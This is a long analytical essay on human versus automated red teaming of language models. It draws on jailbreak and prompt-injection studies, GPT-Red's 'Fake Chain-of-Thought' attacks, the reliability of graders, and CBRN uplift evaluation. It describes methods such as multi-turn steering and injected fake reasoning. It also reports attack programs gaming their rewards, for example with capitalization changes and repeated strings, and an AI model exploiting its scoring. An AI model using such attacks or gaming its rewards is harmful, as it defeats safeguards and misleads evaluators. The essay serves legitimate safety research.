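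Programs are well suited to this kind of attack because the answers can be combined with simple arithmetic and the attacker can check the final guess. It is harder to judge when a dozen individually harmless answers about chemistry add up to dangerous help, because someone has to know which pieces a malicious person would lack and which of those are easy to find elsewhere.

### Conversations against single messages

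The best-known evidence that people are better than attack programs at long conversations is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced red teamers tried to get 240 kinds of harmful output from a small Llama 3 model with one of four added defenses. Up to three people tried each request, one after another, each with 30 minutes and no knowledge of the others' attempts. Reviewers checked the successes, and GPT-4o made the final decision. Six attack programs tried the same requests on the three publicly available defenses. For the fourth, Cygnet, the figures for programs come from its developers' own tests, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human figure.

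| Defense | People | Best single program | Any of the six programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% (fewer programs) |

According to the paper's summary, people achieved success rates above 70% against defenses that had reported single-digit rates for automated attacks. In these results, that contrast holds for LAT and Cygnet. People succeeded on only about half the requests against RR, and the automated attacks combined succeeded on more than two thirds against DERTA.

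A larger problem with reading this as a comparison between people and programs is that the people could converse with the target for as long as their time allowed, while every program had to succeed with a single message. The study therefore changed both the type of attacker and the number of turns. To separate their effects, someone would also have to test people limited to one message and programs that could hold a conversation. One such program, Crescendo, already existed, but its developers hadn't released the code when Li and colleagues ran their tests.

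About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. The other 8% succeeded on about 6% of requests, averaged over the four defenses, which is close to the best single program's rate against RR and LAT. This makes it plausible that much of the human lead came from the extra turns, although people limited to one message might succeed more often than 6% of the time, since they would probably write it differently and put more effort into it.

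Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't a one-to-one comparison and doesn't show that human red teaming is superior. Some of the attacks in their collection depend entirely on conversation. In one type, each message seems harmless on its own, and only the series amounts to a harmful request. Defenses trained mostly on single messages were probably weak against such attacks, whether the attacker was a person or a program.

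The number of turns alone does not easily explain why people broke Cygnet more often than RR, even though Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better. A developer who ranked the two defenses by their automated results would have got the order wrong for human attackers. Some subjects, such as harassment and bullying, were also harder for the programs than for people.

Li and colleagues also tested a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. The red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled within the 30-minute limit, so the team gave them 240 hours in total to work on 43 questions as they liked. Their success rate at recovering the knowledge was about 26 percentage points higher than that of all six programs combined, but lower than their own rate on any of the four defenses in the main test. A person can be skilled at steering a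 conversation without knowing which technical answer to steer it towards, and Li and colleagues suspect that an attacker may need expertise in the field.

### Is GPT-Red's weakness one of kind or of practice?

Programs can now hold these conversations too. GPT-Red's training included jailbreaks in which it steers a conversation over several messages before making the harmful request. For example, it might start with an ordinary discussion of a software bug and move towards help with malware. Wallace and colleagues report that it had "non-trivial" success in every setting it trained in, but they don't give a separate rate for long conversations.

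SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes GPT-Red as weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited at hiding instructions in images. It adds that OpenAI will have human testers cover these gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* names the same two weaknesses. Neither article gives figures for such attacks or compares GPT-Red with people on them. "Weak" may mean only that GPT-Red does worse on these attacks than on single planted texts, where it excels, and it could still be better than most human testers.

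The simplest explanation is that GPT-Red had less training on both. For images, I see little reason to look for another, since the program already had the tools.

GPT-Red could use an image generator, and in one example it produced a realistic receipt from the coffee shop in the scenario, with the attacker's link printed on it. GPT-Red would probably get better at such cases with more training on them.

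Long conversations may be harder to learn for reasons that more practice doesn't remove. If each message has ten reasonable versions, a conversation of ten messages can go ten billion ways. An attacker that is rewarded only at the end also learns little about which message made the difference. People face the same number of possibilities, but they can often tell from a reply whether the conversation is going well. A language model can do this to some extent, and training should improve it, so the difficulty seems likely to slow progress rather than block it permanently.

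The way OpenAI scores jailbreaks could be a more lasting obstacle. During training, a rubric measures how close the target's output comes to the most harmful answer possible. This suits a conversation that ends in one plainly harmful reply. If the harm comes from a combination of replies that are each acceptable, GPT-Red may get little reward for finding it unless someone has written a rubric for the combination. More training with the same rubric would then make GPT-Red better at the kinds of conversations that score well and leave the others unexplored.

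To find out why an attack program lags behind skilled people in conversations, a developer could train it as much on conversations as on single messages, then test the program and the people on the same scenarios, both in a single turn and over many. If the program caught up on conversations that end in a harmful reply, but not on those where the harm comes from several answers combined, the scoring would be the likely cause of the remaining gap.

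### Pattern reading when the program isn't linear

The old argument for relying on people to read patterns assumed that the alternative was a weighted sum. A language model is a neural network, whose layers transform the results of earlier layers nonlinearly, so it can form terms like the *xy* in the accounting example without anyone adding them by hand. How it processes a word depends on the words around it. Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks exploit this kind of dependence by imitating the target's own reasoning about its current task, and the imitation has to fit that task to be convincing.

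A program that can represent a pattern may still fail to find it or recognize it as harmful. But considering facts together no longer gives people an advantage by itself. Their advantage has to come from something the program lacks, such as a fact outside the conversation or knowledge of which combinations matter. Someone who works at a women's shelter may know that the name of a child's school and the time of a swimming lesson are enough to find a mother in hiding. A program could search for conversations that reveal both, but only after someone told it, or it learned from its training data, that the pair is dangerous.

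Goldberg gave experts a similar role wherever outcomes are available to check a formula. He wanted them to work as scientists, discovering new cues and better ways to combine them, and to leave individual judgments to the formula. He also thought that a model of an expert could take over routine cases when no outcomes were available.

The modern equivalent is to train an attack program on human attacks. Li and colleagues published 537 of their testers' successful conversations partly for this purpose. A linear model of a clinician discards any patterns the clinician used, but a language model trained on these conversations could also learn the testers' patterns and apply them to thousands of new requests. However, before publishing the collection, they removed many of the conversations about biological, chemical and computer security, so a program trained on the public version would have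 the fewest examples of some of the most dangerous subjects.

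## Noticing new attacks and new kinds of harm

A program can learn a pattern from human attacks only after some person has noticed it. Meehl was most willing to credit experts with this ability to notice facts that nobody had planned for. In his 1954 book, he imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, based on facts such as his age and academic field. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still trust the 90% figure, however well the formula works for professors in general.

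In a broken-leg case, the formula's forecast is plainly wrong because it leaves out a rare fact. The formula omits the fact because few of the records used to build it would include a broken leg, so a statistician would have almost no data for estimating its weight. A person can work out the consequence without records by knowing what people use their legs for.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in a 1989 *Science* article that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula see too many facts as "broken legs" that justify an exception, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

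Suppose an expert reviews a formula's 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts. In 15 cases she rightly overrules the formula because she notices a decisive fact it leaves out. She also overrules it in 60 other cases that seem exceptional to her, but the formula was right in 48 of those and wrong in 12. She has corrected 27 errors and created 48, so there are now 21 more errors than before her review. Yet she can truthfully say that she caught 27 mistakes, and she will probably remember the 15 striking ones best.

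If the formula is right in 80% of ordinary cases, her 60 doubtful overrides were no better than random, because the formula was right in 48 of them, which is also 80%. On average, randomly overriding a formula with accuracy *a* creates *a* errors and removes 1 − *a*, so each override adds 2*a* − 1 errors overall, or 0.6 here. The 15 real broken legs therefore offset 25 random overrides, and she made 60. If the formula were right 95% of the time, they would offset only about 17, so an expert has to override a more accurate formula more sparingly.

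### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail decisions offer a large real-world test. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. The law directs the judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. Judges can overrule the algorithm for any reason, and they did so in 18% of all cases and in more than half of those where it recommended detention.

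A judge might overrule the algorithm just because she is more lenient, without disagreeing about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody knows what a detained person would have done if released, so the team estimated those outcomes from similar people whom more lenient judges had released. They could do this because the city assigned judges to cases almost at random.

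At the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The skilled judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They had similar backgrounds, politics and years of experience to the rest, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To find out what set them apart, Angelova and colleagues adapted Goldberg's experiment with clinicians and built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from only the facts the algorithm also had. The skilled judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so the other facts they used must have helped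 them. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that those other facts mostly added noise.

For example, the less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important, while the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

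The earlier research they cite mostly agrees. Hiring managers who often overruled recommendations ended up with worse hires, and many doctors who departed from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know more.

The bail judges had little chance to learn anything special about a case. They usually decided from a short written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. A tester who has spent a week with a model may have better grounds for a suspicion. Still, these results are a good reason to ask for an expert's track record before letting them overrule a procedure that works.

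### Suspicions that someone can check

The expert in the example made things worse because her overrides were final. If she could have checked each suspicion before acting on it, she would have made 75 checks, corrected 27 errors and created none. Red teams can often check their suspicions this way, and a wrong guess wastes little effort. A tester who thinks a chatbot has behaved oddly can repeat the conversation and see whether the behavior recurs.

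Seeing too many exceptions is therefore a serious fault in a judge but a much milder one in a tester. It matters more in a tester if checking each suspected exception takes an expert several hours, or if testers can reproduce the behavior but can't agree on whether it is harmful.

### New attacks and new harms

A tester can discover a new way to cause a known harm, or a harm that nobody had listed. At the garden shop, the known harm is that the chatbot reveals the staff discount word, so an original trick for extracting the word is a new attack. Suppose a tester posing as a teacher asks what to plant in a nursery school's garden, and the chatbot recommends foxglove, which is poisonous. If the shop has thought only about its discount word, this is a new harm, and producing it may not require a trick.

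Because an attack program needs a stated goal, people should have a larger advantage in finding new harms. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe how two recent programs use reinforcement learning to pursue such a goal. An attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 if the target carries out the attacker's task, and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with others in the same group:

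*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely in future and attempts with a negative *A* less likely.

Suppose the program makes eight attempts to get the discount word and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If one of the failed attempts made the chatbot recommend foxglove for the nursery school, that attempt also scores −0.58, and the program becomes less likely to try anything similar. A person looking for the discount word would probably record the foxglove answer.

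If this argument is right, programs can compete with people at finding new attacks but will lag behind at finding new harms. There is some evidence on both points, though none of these studies gave people and programs the same open-ended search and compared the results.

### The voice imitation in GPT-4o

Ahmad and colleagues use GPT-4o's imitation of its user's voice as their example of how human testers discover new risks. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* reports that the model occasionally continued a sentence in a voice like the user's without being asked. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's safety, the company asked testers to explore what the model could do and assess new risks, as well as test its safeguards. In the fourth phase of testing, 65 testers held live conversations with near-final versions of the model through a phone app.

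Anyone who hears their own voice coming from a phone will know that something is wrong, even without a rule for it. A grader that read only transcripts would have missed the problem, because the words could be ordinary.

The example is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Decoder lists unauthorized voice generation among the risks that the tests examined, so OpenAI may already have worried that users would ask for imitations. In that case, the surprise was that the model did it unprompted. The Decoder also says that developers observed the behavior during the tests, so it is unclear whether an outside tester noticed it first. A program that compared the two voices in every conversation could also have found it, if someone had thought to run one.

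Ahmad and colleagues consider outside testers particularly valuable when a model gains a new ability or a new form of interaction, as happened with speech. At that stage, there may be no reliable automated test, and developers may not know what a good one should measure. OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions for exploratory work.

People find new attacks as well as new harms. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found a type of wording that got past its defenses against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI already knew about this harm, and it strengthened the defenses before release.

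### A new class of attack from a program

In 2025 there was little sign that programs were inventing new attacks. Nasr and colleagues describe their methods as existing ideas that they applied carefully and adapted to each defense. They print one successful attack from their search program and say that it uses a common technique. They also found that the same types of attack worked on models with or without a defense that relies on added instructions. But this shows only that the program didn't need a new idea, since it could score well with old ones.

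But a year later, OpenAI reported that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered a new class of prompt injection, which it calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks. These succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had trained later models on attacks from GPT-Red and its precursors. Wallace and colleagues say that these attacks work reliably on a wide range of models. Like GPT-Red's other elaborate attacks, they appeared only later in training.

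Another team discovered the same attack at about the same time as GPT-Red's precursor, but Wallace and colleagues maintain that it was new when their program found it. If so, programs can do more than vary what people have already invented, at least for attacks.

The discovery also fits the other half of the prediction. OpenAI had specified the harms in advance, such as sending out private data or deleting files, and the program found a new way to cause them. Someone at OpenAI presumably had to read the successful attacks to notice that many shared an idea, because the reward recorded only that each one had worked.

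New classes of attack matter because training against familiar ones protects a model only partly against others. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user. OpenAI also kept some strong indirect attacks, and some whole types of task, out of the model's training, and in tests on these GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. Direct and indirect attacks differ in difficulty, so novelty may not explain the whole gap.

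OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from the Gray Swan contest on GPT-5.6, and none succeeded, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. This result is weak evidence about human inventiveness, because people wrote those attacks in 2025 for older models and might well think of something else if they faced GPT-5.6.

### Why attack programs repeat themselves

An attack program that can find a new trick may still use it over and over. Suppose trick A works on 60 of 100 tasks, and trick B works on only 30, but 20 of those are tasks on which A fails. A program that always uses A succeeds in 60% of its attempts, whereas one that chooses between A and B at random succeeds in 45%. If the program can't predict which trick will work on a task, training will push it towards using only A, even though the two together would break 80 tasks.

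Researchers call this mode collapse. The formula for *A* shows why it can be hard to escape. Once a trick works every time, all eight attempts in a group earn a reward of 1, so no reward differs from the group's average. The program therefore learns nothing from the group, and nothing pushes it to try a different trick.

People repeat themselves too, as the 63 near-copies from a single contestant in the Gray Swan contest showed. But a person may try something new out of boredom or to win a prize for originality, while a program will vary its attacks only if its reward favors variety.

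### Measuring variety and gaming the measure

The two programs that He and colleagues examined, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both have features meant to keep their attacks varied. PISmith gives a bonus for less predictable word choices but cuts it once enough attempts succeed, so the pressure to explore weakens as soon as the program has found one trick that works.

RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding attacks for differing from one another. One measure counts the short runs of words that two attacks share. Another compares the attacks' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and treats attacks as different if these are far apart.

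Both measures apply to the whole text of an attack, so an attack can score as new when only its wording has changed. An attack that tries to make an agent send money to a certain account will share few words with one that tries to make it forward a certain email, even if both rely on the same trick. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their program learned to earn the reward for variety by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start, while using the same strategy as before.

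He and colleagues tried to measure the strategies themselves. Their system, PIPETTE, first has a language model describe how each successful attack diverts the agent from its task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. It turns the descriptions into embeddings, then looks for a small set of basic strategies from which it can rebuild them all. In mathematical terms, it minimizes

½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α*‖*Γ*‖₁.

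Here *X* contains the embeddings of the descriptions, *D* contains the basic strategies, and *Γ* contains the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term is large if the strategies reconstruct the embeddings poorly. The second is large if the descriptions use many strategies at once, and the constant *α* sets its weight. The result is a kind of dictionary in which an attack can combine several entries.

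When the program produces another attack, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully the strategies in the dictionary explain it. PIPETTE converts the rating to a score *E* between 0 and 1 and adds a reward of

*s* · (1 − *E*),

where *s* is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A successful attack that merely rewords a known strategy might get a rating of 5, which makes *E* equal to 1 and the extra reward 0. A successful attack with a rating of 2 has an *E* of 0.25 and earns 0.75. Multiplying by *s* keeps the program from earning the reward with nonsense that no known strategy explains.

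PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals so that a new strategy soon stops earning extra reward. It also keeps the old entries, because otherwise the program could return to an earlier strategy once that strategy was no longer in the dictionary.

This measure is harder to game than counting shared words, but it still depends on the language models that describe and rate the attacks. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the ratings against human judgments. A program might learn to write attacks that the models describe in unfamiliar terms but that a human expert would recognize as known ones.

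### When more attacks gave a weaker defense

Repetition matters most when a developer uses the attacks to train a better-defended model. He and colleagues ran PISmith and RL-Hammer on the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of these and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

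The team then used reinforcement learning to retrain a fresh copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. One was a fixed set of attacks, and the other two were search programs that could make about 250 attempts at each task. The model trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked on 47.5% of tasks by whichever of the three worked best, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

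He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second retraining method, which teaches the model to copy what it would have done without the attack. They also tested attacks collected by PIPETTE. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
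| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced a weaker defense than RL-Hammer's in three of four comparisons, but only the first difference is larger than two tasks. If the two results in that comparison came from separate samples of 40 tasks, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large somewhat more than one time in twenty. On Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those comparisons hardly test whether a larger collection helps. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages describe known weak spots rather than an agent's everyday risk.

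PIPETTE's attacks gave the best defense in all four rows. It also collected the most attacks, with 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, so a large collection evidently does no harm by itself. PISmith's extra attacks seem to have helped little because many repeated the same few strategies.

He and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how well the strategies in each collection accounted for the fixed set of unseen attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score on Qwen leveled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after early training, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This supports the explanation, although the score comes from the same kind of unvalidated rating that PIPETTE uses in training. The collections also differed in size and in how the programs sampled their attacks, and He and colleagues don't claim that a lack of variety was the only cause.

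A developer learns little from the number of successful attacks without also knowing how many strategies they used. This also applies to attacks written by people, so if a contest produces thousands of successful attacks, a developer should sort them by strategy before comparing them with a program's.

### Looking for harm without a list

PIPETTE broadens the search for attacks but not for harms. An attack with a completely new strategy gets no credit unless it achieves its assigned goal, so the foxglove answer would still count as a failure.

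Auditing programs don't need an exact rule for success. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, a person writes a short description of a situation to explore. One language model then simulates the user and any software around the target, and another scores the conversations for several kinds of worrying behavior, such as deceiving the user. A developer could instruct such a program to report anything a sensible person would object to, and a capable model would probably flag a suggestion to put foxglove, which is poisonous, in a nursery school.

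That weakens the argument that programs can't find harms nobody has listed. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people consider harmful, and can apply what it learned to situations its developer never thought of. The search is then limited by what the model judging the conversations has learned and what information it receives. That model may miss a harm that leaves no trace in a transcript, like GPT-4o's voice imitation, or one that only people in a particular job or town would recognize.

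Researchers can use auditing games to compare how well people and programs find bad behavior when given only a general instruction to look for it. They train a fault into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. AuditBench is a collection of such models. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can score people and programs in the same way.

But somebody has to think of a fault before planting it, so these games can't include a harm that nobody has imagined. To come closer to testing for such harms, a developer could collect faults that were discovered only after a model's release, then give the original model to people and programs with no information about those faults. The programs would need to use language models trained before the faults were discovered, because a newer model's training data may describe them.

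## Judging severity and knowing how much was missed

After testers find a fault, someone has to judge how serious it is, and the developer also wants to know how many others the testers missed. These judgments often include a probability, as when a tester says that an attack will "almost certainly" work on the released model, and later events sometimes show whether the tester was right.

### Calibration and the Brier score

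When a well-calibrated forecaster says that each of many events has a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The most common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

*B* = average of (*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

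Suppose three testers each predict whether ten attacks on the garden shop's chatbot will work, and six of them do.

| Tester | Forecasts | Attacks that worked | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% for all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 60% for all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.24 |
| Cleo | 80% for five, 40% for the other five | 4 of the first five, 2 of the others | 0.20 |

Ann's penalty is only 0.01 for each success but 0.81 for each failure, so she scores worse than someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. Ben is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the team which attack to try first. Cleo is equally well calibrated and can also tell better attacks from worse ones.

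The score splits into three parts that show this. Ann's 0.33 is the sum of 0.24 for the unpredictability of the attacks (0.6 × 0.4) and a penalty of 0.09 for poor calibration, the square of the gap between 90% and 60%. Cleo has no calibration penalty, and she gets a reduction of 0.04 (0.2 squared) because the success rates in her two groups, 80% and 40%, each differ from the overall 60% by 0.2.

Most people are more like Ann than Ben. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed experiments in which people answered questions and stated how sure they were. People were often overconfident, especially on hard questions, and often underconfident on easy ones. Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains roughly 70% of the time. Political experts are more typical. Philip Tetlock collected their predictions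 for many years and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

### When experience improves judgment

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals with impressive intuition. In 2009 they set out to find where they disagreed, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues worth learning, and people must have plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback. Both conditions hold for someone forecasting rain and neither for someone predicting the fall of a government. Kahneman and Klein also warned that feeling confident is no sign that either condition holds.

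Red teaming mixes judgments that meet these conditions with others that don't.

| Judgment | Is the environment regular? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Will this attack get past the target? | Until the developer changes the target | Within seconds or minutes |
| Does the reply really answer the request? | Mostly | Quick, if someone who knows the subject reads it |
| Would the reply help someone cause harm? | Partly | Almost never |
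| How many failures are left? | Hardly | Late and incomplete, after release |

A tester can therefore become very good at breaking models without getting better at ranking the results by danger. Even the fast feedback on attacks is noisy, so a tester may draw the wrong lesson from a single success. Dziemian and colleagues judged each attack in their contest only once, and when they reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

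Nobody can get feedback on whether they have judged the gravest harms correctly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model helped novices plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts rated how likely each plan was to succeed, but no one may carry out a plan to check the ratings. Gupta and colleagues call this limit irreducible.

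### Program checks, model graders and human referees

When a harm is a specific action, a program can check for it. Dziemian and colleagues combined such a check with a model grader. The program compared the agent's actions with the harmful action named in the scenario. The model grader then scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and each score had to pass a threshold of 7. One criterion was always whether the reply concealed the attack. The grader didn't see the attacker's text, which presumably made it harder for an attack to manipulate the grader. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both the program and the model, seven used only the program, and two used only the model.

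The second part lowered the success rates a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the model grader passed only about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5% success rate that Dziemian and colleagues report. For Claude Opus 4.5, the grader passed 24%. A developer who worries about the harmful action whether or not the user notices would want the higher rates, which count every harmful action. The team chose the threshold from experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on this one, so a threshold of 6 or 8 might have produced somewhat different rates.

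Automatic checks also make mistakes. Nasr and colleagues found some in their contest and had human judges settle appeals. Appeals mostly restore points that were wrongly lost, because contestants have no reason to report points they wrongly gained. Search programs can't appeal, so the procedure may have slightly favored people in the comparison.

Nasr and colleagues also saw an attacking model learn to exploit its scoring. They trained the model to make a target output a certain phrase and rewarded it according to how probable the phrase became. The model soon learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which exploited a known tendency of language models and revealed nothing about the defense. The team had to check by hand that the attacks they counted weren't tricks of this sort.

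### How well model graders agree with people

Some studies find that model graders agree closely with people. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades with the researchers' own labels. The two agreed on whether an answer was unsafe in 91% of 80 cases, and on whether the model had wrongly refused a harmless request in 79% of 104 cases. The researchers had deliberately picked hard cases, in which the grader had rated two similar models differently.

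Raw agreement can flatter a grader, because two raters who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

With chance agreement at 50%, the two figures become 0.82 and 0.58. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.82 between a model grader and doctoral students with safety expertise, each based on only 25 cases.

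*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four automatic graders did little better than guessing on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and compared the graders with 6,642 human labels. On replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the chance that one grader, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

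Part of the gap between these studies comes from how the team chose replies for labeling. People labeled only replies that a fifth grading model had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any grader would get right. The graders were also older, specialized models. The result does show that a flag from one of them is weak evidence, which matters because a red team calculates its success rate by counting flags. It doesn't show that graders are useless on everything a red team collects.

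Grader errors are a bigger problem when an attacker makes many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at a scenario has a 63% chance of at least one flag, even if the target never does anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the example of Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts and keeps the reply a grader scores highest. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful.

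This correction can only lower a success rate, because nobody labeled the replies that the first grader had marked safe. Graders also miss real successes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of harmful replies in the same dataset raised the share that a grader missed by as much as 0.24. Under deliberate attack, some graders marked every harmful reply safe.

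Choosing a different grader can change a result more than choosing a different attack. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of attacks that unfold over several messages, reports that two newer graders differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for the same two target models. A vote among several graders does not always fix this, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Collecting several flagged replies for each request works better. If each flag has a 30% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, five flags give an 83% chance of at least one real success.

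### Alarming text and useful help

The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* recorded whether the model had complied, so a reply containing malicious code that wouldn't run still counted as harmful. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model's training to refuse has failed, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the reply is.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how jailbreaks affect the accuracy of a model's answers, without asking anyone to judge a weapon recipe. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. All eight got past the refusals on mathematics, but the answers were often wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 92%. If the same happens with dangerous questions, some successful jailbreaks produce instructions that would fail, and a layperson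 couldn't tell because incorrect synthesis instructions read much like correct ones.

Model graders have a similar weakness. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that they tend to overrate replies that promise a step-by-step guide and then provide nothing.

The best direct comparison between a model grader and specialists comes from chemistry and biology. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts in chemical and biological safety score 50 conversations for how well the target resisted an attacking program, and another 50 replies for how harmful they were. The experts didn't know which model had produced each one or how the grader, GPT-4o-mini, had scored it. All scores ran from 0 to 100.

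| | Resistance to attack | Harmfulness of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, three experts | 59 | 42 |
| Average score, model grader | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Agreement among experts (1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Correlation of rankings, grader and experts | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The grader put the items in roughly the right order, but its scores were off in two ways. It rated the targets as more resistant to attacks than the experts did, which understates the danger, and rated the replies as more harmful, which overstates it. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't fix this, because the size of the errors varied. Its resistance scores were 17 points too high on conversations it labelled safe and 40 points too high on those it labelled unsafe. Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, which was old and small by September 2026,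 and a stronger model might do better.

Even specialists can find a model's text impressive when it gives users little practical help. Gupta and colleagues asked experts whether the model's instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and the experts said yes in 69% of chemical cases and 19% of biological ones. But novices who planned with the model did better than novices who had only a search engine in just one field, the radiological, by the study's full standard. (Amazon, which ran the study, then changed the model, and the changed model did not meet that standard when retested.) Judging whether text is dangerous therefore requires comparing what readers can do with it to what they could already do without it.

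Security specialists have an easier task, because they can run code and see what it does. But the same code may protect a network or break into one. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* how their company, Scale AI, deals with this. A grader first scores the request without reading the reply, because the same request looks innocent next to a harmless reply and malicious next to a dangerous one. The grader then scores the reply by what the user would still have to do. Someone who gets an explanation must still write the code and find a victim, whereas someone who gets working code only has to find the victim.

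A rule combines the two scores to place each finding in one of three severity classes. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Combining scores by rule, as in the trait method from hiring, should avoid some of the inconsistency of judging by overall impression. Graders score a conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a tool count as the tool. Oathout and colleagues also count a refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

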